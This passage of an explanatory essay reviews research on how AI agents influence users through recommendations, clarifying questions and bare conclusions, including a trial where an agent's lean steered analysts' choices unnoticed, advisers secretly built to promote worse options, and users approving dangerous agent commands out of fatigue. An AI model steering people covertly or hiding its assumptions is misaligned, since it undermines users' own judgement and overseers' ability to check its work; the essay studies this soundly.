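| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | .110 | No |
| Dropping a position already taken | +53 points | < .001 | Yes |

The evidence that analysts drop their positions when the agent disagrees comes from 38 cases in which the analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued for changing it at two points, the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

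The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured rolling the service out, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Once analysts had an estimate, the board's threshold largely determined their recommendation. An analyst who had estimated a gain of 6% could hardly advise closing the service. The trial found no significant evidence that the agent persuaded analysts to contradict their own estimates, but with 50 participants it could easily have missed a real effect of 18 percentage points.

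The agent may have influenced the final recommendation indirectly, through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Similarly, an office manager who checks only the final choice of supplier could miss the agent's earlier decision to leave out delivery charges.

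### Owning a decision and weighing it

After the task, the analysts explained their choices in a questionnaire, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in at least one answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

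These figures are less damning than they may sound. The questionnaire asked why the analyst had chosen one option over the other, and a reason that came from the agent is still a good answer to that. Someone persuaded to adopt a colleague's method would probably also repeat the colleague's arguments without mentioning the colleague. Repeating the agent's arguments also suggests that participants read them rather than just clicking "accept". Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along with the agent and, when asked for a reason, gave the only one they had seen.

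The ratings of ownership matter most for the argument about recommendations. The analysts had every sign that the decisions were theirs, and most felt that the result was theirs, but the coin still determined most of the analysis. People can evidently feel that a result is theirs without having weighed the options much themselves. Analysts who followed the agent on all four analytical decisions were also about as confident in their conclusions as those who departed from it at least once (71 and 73 on a scale from 0 to 100).

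The same problem affects statistics about who decides what in ordinary use. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures may overstate how much users contribute. The analyst who typed "let use you recomendation" made a planning decision only by approving the agent's idea.

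### What the trial can and cannot settle

The researchers chose decisions with two defensible options for this trial, so going along with the agent was not a mistake and doesn't count as overreliance in the usual sense. An analyst short of time might reasonably let the agent pick.

The harm appears when many people do this with the same agent. Without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to the German technology site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Ten teams analysing the cooperative's data separately could then reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for confirmation. A reviewer would find no errors, since each choice is defensible.

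The agent in the trial gave plenty of reasons for its own side but rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. By the test above, participants may not have been able to name a fact that would change its advice. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% of them the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants might have had more room to disagree if the agent had said what its recommendations depended on. Turner suggests telling the agent to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Users can put this in a standing instruction file.

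Expertise seems to have given participants little protection from the agent's influence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, adds that research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce that influence. However, the participants were experienced in the method but new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis work. Someone who had run a farming cooperative for ten years might have had firm views on whether to measure yield per hectare.

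The researchers also told the agent to take a side, used a single task with synthetic data, and registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations seem unlikely to explain away a 72-point effect, but agents in ordinary use may push their preferences less consistently.

The trial's largest gap here is that every participant got recommendations. No group had an agent that gave bare conclusions, so the trial shows that recommendations can strongly influence decisions, but not that they do worse than bare conclusions. Without that comparison, I can only guess that they do better. If the agent had silently chosen yield per hectare and reported only the estimated gain, many analysts might never have noticed there was a choice, and the agent's lean might have determined more than 86% of decisions.

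### Approving an agent's plan

An agent can also present its plan before starting work. The plan is then a kind of recommendation, because the user can accept or change the proposed steps before the agent carries them out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 participants and six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight and paying by credit card. In a simulated environment, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out using tools. The study examined what happened when users took part in the planning, the execution, or both.

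Involving users helped when they repaired a poor plan or fixed an error during execution, but in some tasks they made the plan worse. Their involvement also failed to calibrate their trust in the outcome. He and colleagues suggest this may be because plausible plans led users to trust the agent when it was wrong.

For example, an agent might plan to search for direct flights, choose the cheapest, enter the passenger's details and pay. The plan looks complete, but the agent could follow every step and still book the wrong Saturday. A user who reads the plan can check whether the steps make sense, but learns little about whether the agent will get each one right. The same goes for the reasons in a recommendation. "Harlow is £8 cheaper" is a sound reason to choose Harlow, but the manager can't tell from it that the agent misread the pack size.

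Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions. That drop in confidence would improve calibration only if it occurred mainly among users who had approved bad plans. The study varied how involved users were, not how the same result was worded, so it is better evidence about how well people scrutinise a proposal than about whether a recommendation works better than a bare conclusion.

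### Acting alone and giving advice in a quiz

People can weigh AI advice quite well in some conditions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. The researchers call these systems agents, and some queried up to four models before answering, but they only answered questions. The systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

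The rules had players rely on AI teammates in two ways. In one kind of round, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer on its own, as an agent does when it acts without asking. A wrong answer could lose the team points and barred the whole team from that question. The players could mute an AI teammate, but had to decide before hearing the next question. In the other kind of round, the AI teammates' answers worked like recommendations. The players first agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and made the final choice.

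Teams' decisions to mute an AI teammate depended most on its recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their teammates active, and teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But in 73% of cases, they muted a teammate after the best moment, when it might already have lost them points. One question opened by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI teammate buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ, and the team promptly asked to mute the teammate.

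When the AI teammates only gave advice, the teams were more accurate than the players or the AI systems alone. Players failed to take up a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%. In 5.5% of cases, they found the right answer when neither they nor the AI had started with it, which shows that they deliberated.

One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and the players said nitrogen. One AI teammate reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained its answer clearly. The players kept nitrogen, which was correct. They would have lost the points if they had chosen the answer with the higher stated confidence. In general, when players and AI disagreed, choosing by stated confidence did little better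 than chance.

Explanations helped when they pointed to something players could check. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. Features that did not indicate correctness, such as the presence of quotations, also swayed them. Agreement could also be harmful, as players failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time when one AI teammate shared their wrong answer.

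I think much of the contrast with Anthropic's trial comes from the order of events. The quiz players had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. The analysts usually heard the agent's view first, when many probably had no view of their own. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for me to be sure. Quiz questions have right answers, the players were experts at the task, and they could argue with each other before deciding.

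Having a view beforehand is also not enough, as the analysts who switched sides showed. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another example, an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best. Some advisers were secretly designed to promote a worse one, and they raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times. In the decisions about money, 79% to 87% of the participants who consulted them still called them helpful.

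These advisers were not agents, and unlike Anthropic's agent they were trying to mislead. But people who had already rated the options and knew the choice was theirs often failed to detect bad advice.

### What the user knows and the agent doesn't

Recommendations can draw on the user's knowledge only if the user knows something about the subject. In Anthropic's coding data, sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice in the subject and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or above. The analysis compared sessions with similar kinds of work, of similar value and in the same month, so easier tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. Claude rated both the users' expertise and the sessions' success from the transcripts, which could have made the two look more closely related than they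 are.

The knowledge that mattered was often unrelated to programming. One example in the report is an accountant who has never used Python but knows how the company closes its books, which the agent does not. The accountant tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, then catches the month-end case that the script mishandles.

However, the accountant supplies most of this knowledge in the initial instructions, so the agent would have it whether its final message was a recommendation or an assertion. Knowledge that users don't think to mention is harder to draw out, and a recommendation may not be enough. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of data analysis with an agent, participants rarely considered alternative approaches unless the display showed them some.

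Participants in Anthropic's trial had little chance to use their own knowledge. The cooperative was fictional, so none of them could have remembered how its farms had fared in last year's drought. Real users of agents may know something relevant, as the office manager does about the printer, but sometimes they ask about a legal system or a programming language they have never dealt with. Asking them to decide in those cases may protect the agent's developer from blame more than it improves the decision.

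### The effort that a clear answer saves

Many people use an agent because they don't want to weigh options. A manager who asks for the cheapest paper has already said what matters, and may find a follow-up question tiresome. On this view, the agent should clearly recommend one option, or just act on it.

The Anthropic trial gives this reply some support. Fifty participants used the agent, and 11 others chose to do the analysis without AI. Those 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the agent users, and 6 of them made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with 3 of the 50 agent users. Because the 11 chose their own group, they may have differed in skill or care, and the comparison is only between working with an agent and working without one. Still, an analyst who accepts a defensible method from the agent and avoids a coding error may well be better off.

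*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal et al., 2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data science hiring test from a major US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and as a result finished less of the test. These are associations among only 20 people who chose how much to delegate, and weaker participants may have delegated because they were struggling.

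Handing decisions back can also do harm. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined a trial of a chatbot that helped people reflect on their careers. People who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their plans and more doubtful than people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The survey asked for each decision once, whereas the chatbot asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful, but the pressing may not have caused their doubt. The trial randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the survey, not to different amounts of pressing, and people who were already doubtful would have hesitated more and so been asked more often.

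Whether a recommendation is worth the user's time depends on a few quantities. Let p be the chance that the manager knows something that should change the order, q the chance that reading the recommendation brings it to mind, and G the value of the change. Let r be the chance that the manager wrongly overrules a good proposal, L the loss when that happens, and t the cost of reading and replying. Making a recommendation is better than placing the order straight away if

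p × q × G > (1 − p) × r × L + t.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager knows of a problem with Harlow, and avoiding it would save £60 in jammed printers and wasted paper. Suppose also that the manager has a 5% chance of wrongly overruling a good proposal, which would lose £8, and that reading and replying takes £1 of the manager's time. The right-hand side is then £1.36 and the left-hand side is £6 × q, so the recommendation is worthwhile if q is above about 23%. If the manager approves everything without thinking, q is close to zero and the recommendation only wastes time. When less is at stake, such as in choosing the colour of paper clips, the agent should just place the order.

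The wording can raise q without adding much to t. A long report on all six suppliers would take several minutes to read and might never mention the printer. The sentence "I have assumed that either brand works in your printer" takes a few seconds to read and draws the manager's attention to the one thing that the manager remembers and the agent could not look up.

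## Saying that more input is needed

The agent could ask the manager, "Is there any brand of paper that your printer has trouble with?" instead of recommending Harlow and hoping that the manager remembers the jammed printer. A clarifying question is a request for information that the agent lacks and the user may have. A question about the missing fact is more likely than a recommendation to remind the user of it. But the work may stop until the manager replies, and an agent that asks about everything saves no time.

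### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure whether it can do a task correctly, or unsure what the user wants. If the paper-buying agent can't confirm Harlow's delivery charge, it can check another page of Harlow's website or start an order to see the total. If it doesn't know whether the manager would accept recycled paper, comparing more suppliers won't help. Past orders might suggest an answer, but often only the manager can give one. Researchers call a request underspecified when it leaves open choices that change the result, as "the cheapest paper" does here.

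A single confidence figure doesn't show whether an agent should compare its options further or ask the user for information. An agent that is 50% confident about which shirt to buy may have found several that look equally good, in which case it should compare them more carefully. Or it may not know the user's size, in which case it should ask.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report the two separately. At each step it writes down two numbers between 0 and 1, with a short explanation of each:

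- Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.
- Action confidence is how likely the agent's next action is to bring the task closer to completion, given how it currently understands the request.

The agent rates its uncertainty about the request before choosing an action. If the rating is 0.5 or above, it must ask a clarifying question. Its confidence in the action doesn't affect whether it must ask. The method needs only written instructions, so developers can use it with commercial models whose inner workings they can't see.

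Matsnev tested the method with five models on a simulated shopping site and on simulated household chores. Half of the tasks were missing details. A shopping request might lose the words "black" and "leather", and a chore might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request. For comparison, Matsnev ran agents that reported a single confidence figure and could ask questions whenever they chose.

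The main score was F1, which combines precision (how often the request was incomplete when the agent asked) and recall (how often the agent asked when the request was incomplete):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Average F1 across the five models | Shopping | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence figure | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence figure, which the agent could reread at later steps | 0.21 | 0.50 |
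| Separate request uncertainty and action confidence | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| An agent that always asks | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the two figures helped considerably, but from a low starting point, as the last row shows. That row follows from half the tasks being incomplete. On shopping tasks, an agent that always asked would have had a higher F1 than Matsnev's method. F1 doesn't count the times an agent is right not to ask, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. With separate figures, the agents on average chose correctly between asking and proceeding on 68% of chores but only 49% of shopping tasks, which is no better than chance. The models also differed greatly. On incomplete shopping requests, GLM-4.7 asked 83% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 10%.

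The extra self-assessment may also have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. The average success rate across all models and tests was 28.6% with one confidence figure and 27.0% with separate figures. In runs that failed only with separate figures, Matsnev found that the agent had often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next. Deleting words from a request also creates neater gaps than real users leave, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary requests.

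### When a question is worth asking

Even if an agent knows that a detail is missing, it shouldn't always ask. Let p be the chance that its best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask if

p × L > c.

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel for a conference and doesn't know whether the user will arrive on Thursday or Friday. Friday seems more likely, but it has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the mistake would cost $150. Guessing would therefore lose $45 on average, while answering a question would take about $5 worth of the user's attention, so the agent should ask. The agent is also slightly unsure whether the user wants breakfast. Guessing has a 2% chance of causing a $20 mistake, an average loss of 40 cents, so the agent should guess rather than ask.

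Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above c/L, the cost of the interruption divided by the cost of the mistake. If an interruption costs $5, this threshold is 3.3% for a $150 mistake and 25% for a $20 mistake.

This rule assumes the user knows the answer and the agent will use it correctly. If the answer would prevent the mistake only some of the time, the left-hand side should be multiplied by that share. Asking about the arrival date would still be worthwhile if the answer prevented the mistake more than 11% of the time. L should be what the user would really lose. If the hotel allows free cancellation and the user is likely to notice the wrong date, the loss may be a few minutes of rebooking instead of $150. c should include any delay, since a user who sees the question three hours later may find the hotel is full.

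The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of p. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance that it has the wrong date, when the true chance is 10%. It would expect to lose $3 by guessing and so would not ask, although the true average loss is $15. The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study overestimated their chances of success by 34 to 55 percentage points. If agents are nearly as overconfident about what their users want, they will ask too rarely even when they follow the rule.

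A question can also reveal a lot about the user without improving the decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. The agent might learn something by asking which airline the user prefers, but not anything that helps it choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive would help. So p has to be the chance of choosing the wrong flight, not the chance of being wrong about some preference.

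### A disclaimer, a request for information, or neither

The rule concerns whether a question leads to a better result, but a question might also change how much the user relies on the agent. *Using agent features to influence user trust, decision making and task outcome* (Herse, Vitale and Williams, 2023) reports the most direct test of this, an online experiment. Participants judged whether chest X-rays showed viral pneumonia, with help from "Assisto", an AI system pictured as a humanoid robot. The researchers recruited 153 people and excluded 35 who didn't seem to take the task seriously, leaving 118 for analysis.

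On each trial, the participant saw an X-ray for four seconds and answered yes or no. One of three messages then appeared:

- No added feature: "A recommendation decision has been made!"
- Disclaimer: a warning that something about this X-ray might affect the system's decision.
- Request: "I require more information before making a recommendation decision."

After the request, participants ticked what they had noticed in the X-ray, such as white spots, clouding or poor contrast. Everyone then saw Assisto's yes or no and gave a final answer. Each of the 20 X-rays appeared three times, once with each message, in random order. Assisto was right 60% of the time with every message.

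In *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, participants changed their first answer on 26% of trials with no added feature, 23% with the disclaimer and 22% with the request for information. Both messages significantly reduced switching, but their effects did not differ significantly. In this experiment, asking for information made people rely on the system slightly less, much as the disclaimer did.

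Less switching does not necessarily mean better calibration. Assisto was equally accurate with all three messages, so the messages did not help participants identify which recommendations to reject. Whether participants should have switched more or less also depends on how well they could classify the X-rays alone. In an earlier test, people usually classified the easy half of the X-rays correctly but did no better than chance on the hard half. Advice that is right 60% of the time is therefore probably worth following on the hard X-rays but not on the easy ones. Participants did switch slightly more on hard X-rays (26%) than on easy ones (23%), and Herse and colleagues found that the effect of each message depended on task difficulty.

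The request also differed from a real clarifying question because the boxes participants ticked never changed Assisto's recommendation. The participants were untrained and had seen the X-ray for only four seconds, so they had little useful information to give. The office manager, by contrast, knows about the printer, and an agent that learns of the problem can choose different paper. Such a request might increase reliance, since the user has reason to think the agent now has what it needs. The experiment therefore shows how people react to being asked, but not what happens when the agent uses the answer.

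In the follow-up, Herse and colleagues simulated a system that chose which message to show. Such a system can't observe trust directly, so it assigns a probability to each of three levels of trust and revises these probabilities as the user responds. (The technical name for this kind of model is a partially observable Markov decision process.) Its evidence was c in the signal detection sense, the user's general leaning towards accepting or rejecting recommendations. After each response,

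new probability of a trust level ∝ chance of that response at that level × chance that the user is now at that level, given the earlier probabilities and the message shown.

Suppose the system starts with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for low, medium and high trust. The user then leans strongly towards accepting, which happens 20% of the time at low trust, 50% at medium and 80% at high. If trust hasn't changed, the new probabilities are about 8%, 47% and 45%. The system then picks the message with the best expected payoff over this and later trials. For example, if the user seems to trust it too much, it might show a disclaimer or ask for information.

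The researchers estimated the model's probabilities from the human experiment and let the system adjust them as it went along. Simulated users were most accurate when the system used these probabilities to choose its messages, less accurate when it never added a disclaimer or request, and least accurate when it chose messages at random. So badly timed disclaimers and requests lowered accuracy compared with using none.

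This result comes from simulated users that the researchers modelled on the same experiment, so we don't yet know whether real people would respond equally well. The system also asked for input to adjust the user's trust, not because it needed the information. Real users who discovered this might reasonably stop answering its questions, even when it did need the information.

### Deep research on incomplete requests

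Deep research agents search in many steps and write long reports with citations. Their users often don't know enough about the subject to ask a precise question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens when details are missing.

They first collected questions that three junior researchers had asked one of these agents over two weeks, and compared the first and final versions of each question. In 176 of the 203 pairs, the final version added details missing from the first. These details were of three kinds: scope, such as a period or population (45% of the 176); precise terminology (37%); and preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to use (33%).

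Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in questions from three existing benchmarks. Three agents (DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools) answered both the complete and incomplete versions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer by how well it met the need stated in the complete question.

When all these details were missing, scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Losing a single kind of detail could also lower scores. On the ResearchQA benchmark, DR Tulu averaged 0.79 on complete questions, 0.62 on questions without their scope and 0.57 on questions with vague terminology. Missing preferences usually lowered scores less.

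Some loss was inevitable, because the scoring used details that the agents never saw. But users who checked the citations would have had trouble noticing the loss, even if the report answered a different question. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them, did not change significantly. With all the details missing, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. (Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't provide explicit citations.)

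For example, one question was about using an inhaled mist of tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood or bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agent could not have learned by searching more that the user meant bleeding after a tonsillectomy.

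The agents searched more widely when details were missing. They moved between parts of a topic more often, and their search terms came less from the user's question and more from what the model had learned in training. They also found more new documents, but did not use them more in later searches. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a high share of search terms found in neither the question nor the documents as a sign that it is guessing what the user wants.

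The researchers sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing anything missing. They had not told the agents that questions might be incomplete. The table gives the results for questions with all three kinds of detail removed, where the original had them.

| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
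|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Agents mostly failed to notice the gap in the request, and when they did notice, they usually made an assumption instead of asking. GPT-5.4 was a partial exception, since it asked more often than it assumed on ResearchQA. The lack of a question from these agents therefore gave users very little evidence that a request was clear enough.

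Stating an assumption did not seem to help. Wen and colleagues compared runs in which the agent stated an assumption with runs in which it noticed nothing missing. They did this under four conditions, one for each of three kinds of missing detail and one for all three together. In three of the four conditions, the runs with stated assumptions lost more quality.

Lower scores on runs with stated assumptions don't show that agents should keep their assumptions to themselves. Agents probably notice large gaps more often than small ones, and large gaps do more damage whatever the agent does about them. Suppose 80 questions have a small gap that lowers the score by 10 points, and 20 have a large gap that lowers it by 40. If an agent notices only the large gaps and recovers 5 points each time by stating a sensible assumption, its runs with stated assumptions lose 35 points and the others lose 10,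 even though every assumption helped.

Two of the study's examples fit this explanation, which is close to one that Wen and colleagues offer. In one, the researchers removed the mention of severity from a question about treating moderate-to-severe eczema with the drug methotrexate, but DR Tulu covered severe cases anyway and kept a perfect score. In the other, they replaced the name of a worm-trapping fungus, *Duddingtonia flagrans*, with "a fungus". DR Tulu, which could hardly have guessed the species, stated that it was interpreting the question in terms of two kinds of fungus, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. To find out whether stating assumptions helps or harms, researchers would have to give agents the same incomplete questions and randomly choose which runs must state their assumptions.

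### Teaching agents when to ask

Some agents recognise when a request is incomplete. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, includes a request to "organize" a list of items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting the list and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder started with less relevant questions, such as how the items were structured, and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked no questions and sorted the list by ascending ID number.

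Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions in coding, finds that methods that rely on the model to decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. It describes Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (2026), one of the methods it compares, as working this way. The paper's own method searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out redundant or irrelevant ones. With a limit of five questions, it achieved the highest F1 of the methods compared for all four coding agents tested.

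Training can improve an agent's judgement further. Matsnev cites the SAGE-Agent project, where training raised a small model's accuracy on clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

CLEAT, the method that Huang and colleagues developed, trains an agent with something close to the p × L > c rule. During training, the researchers pause a simulated task and continue it several times from the same point. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, such as when the user has to arrive. In the others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

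value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

For example, if the agent books a suitable flight in 80% of the continuations where it asks and 60% of those where it doesn't, the question's value is 20 percentage points. If the two rates are equal, the value is zero, even if the answer reveals a lot about the user. Any penalty the simulation applies for asking reduces this value.

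A second, smaller model learns to predict these values, while the agent learns to choose useful questions and act on the answers. When given a new task, the trained system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and repeats this process until no question has a predicted value above zero.

Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In a travel-planning test, it scored 26.7% before CLEAT training and 63.7% after, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative method. Its accuracy in judging whether instructions were incomplete rose from 65.7% to 84.0%, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests, although some margins were tiny, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on customer service tasks for a telecoms company.

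The value of a question changed as the agent learned, because a better agent can make more use of an answer but can also do more without one. When the researchers fitted the predictions to the untrained agent and never updated them, scores were 1.3 to 6.7 points lower. They also tried favouring questions that revealed the most about the user. On airline and telecoms tasks, this did worse than training without this guidance, perhaps because the questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

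On one set of requests with missing information, even the trained agent resolved every missing point only 34.9% of the time. The users were also simulated. This made it easy to restart a conversation from the same point many times, which is almost impossible with real users, but the simulated users didn't get bored, misunderstand a question or change their minds. These experiments show that training can produce more useful questions, but they didn't measure whether this led people to trust the agent more appropriately.

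### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In the analysis of agent autonomy from the first section, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic.

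This suggests that Claude Code has some sense of when it needs help. But as Anthropic acknowledges, it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. The company also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
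| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% are clearly questions about what the user meant. A choice between approaches may depend on the user's preferences, or it may be a technical matter that the agent could settle by testing both.

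Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude Code also failed to ask some questions it should have. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the agent could probably have asked for some of this information. Anthropic's study of Claude Code and expertise found that each instruction sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred, so an agent that misunderstands an instruction and doesn't ask about it may build many actions on the mistake.

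### Approval fatigue and the cost of asking

Users have to pay attention to an agent's questions, and they don't always find it worthwhile. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. They used a language model to identify what each poster cared about, such as cost or reliability, and whether the agent had provided it. In posts that described the work of supervising the agent, it mostly had not provided what the poster cared about. One poster complained of repeatedly approving a plan that the agent never started.

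Of the posts about approval steps and other chances to intervene, 67.7% described the agent as providing what the poster cared about, compared with 54.6% of all posts. So being consulted may bother users less than having to watch and check the agent continually. These are percentages of posts, not people, and users with strong opinions are probably more likely to post.

Frequent requests can also make users careless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain that supervising an agent is demanding because users have to pursue their own goal at the same time. To judge a request properly, users need to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done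 and foresee what the next action might cause, usually with little help from the interface.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe. In a more informative test, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the software vendor Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

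The decline fits approval fatigue, but people missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Many may not have understood the commands well enough to judge them, in which case fewer prompts would help only a little. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made a mode with such a classifier the default on most of its Claude Code plans, so users see far fewer prompts. The company benefits commercially when agents run longer without stopping, but the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

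Permission prompts differ from clarifying questions because a user can approve a command without reading it, but has to think at least briefly to say whether they arrive on Thursday or Friday. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Perhaps people pay more attention to requests that are rarer and concern what they want, though plans may also contain more to object to. None of these figures measures how quickly people tire of clarifying questions.

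If users do tire, asking a question also does harm by making them answer later ones carelessly. Suppose a question would save the user $6 on average and take $5 worth of attention. Under the simple rule, the agent should ask, but if the interruption also makes the user careless enough to lose another $2 on later questions, it should guess instead. An agent may reduce these losses by asking its most important questions together at the start, while the user is still thinking about the task. It can't do this for questions that arise only during the work, such as what to do when the hotel turns out to be full.

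## Conclusions presented without context

An agent can't ask the user about every open choice, and most agents make assumptions even when they could ask. Once the work is finished, the agent can tell the user about those choices or give only a bare conclusion, which is the result without the assumptions, alternatives, obstacles or doubts behind it.

### What a bare conclusion leaves out

*Agentic Path Maps* opens with a teacher planning a school trip. The teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and 6 adults, giving the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. The agent returns a price. The teacher reviews the agent's steps, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, the aquarium charges extra because the agent had assumed that every child lived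 in the state and bought residents' tickets.

The researchers call a price like this task-valid but not user-valid, because it fits everything in the request but is wrong for this teacher. Checking the agent's steps wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the agent read the right page and copied the price correctly. The teacher would have to know already that the price depends on where the children live.

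The agent's answer could be missing four kinds of context. The dollar figure and the last two rows in the table below are invented.

| Missing context | What happened | A sentence that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent took all the children to be state residents | "This price is for state residents." |
| Rejected alternative | The agent passed over the standard price | "Non-residents pay $6 more each." |
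| Obstacle | The page on school groups would not load | "I could not check whether schools get a discount." |
| Doubt | The aquarium may change its prices before the trip | "The price may go up before your visit." |

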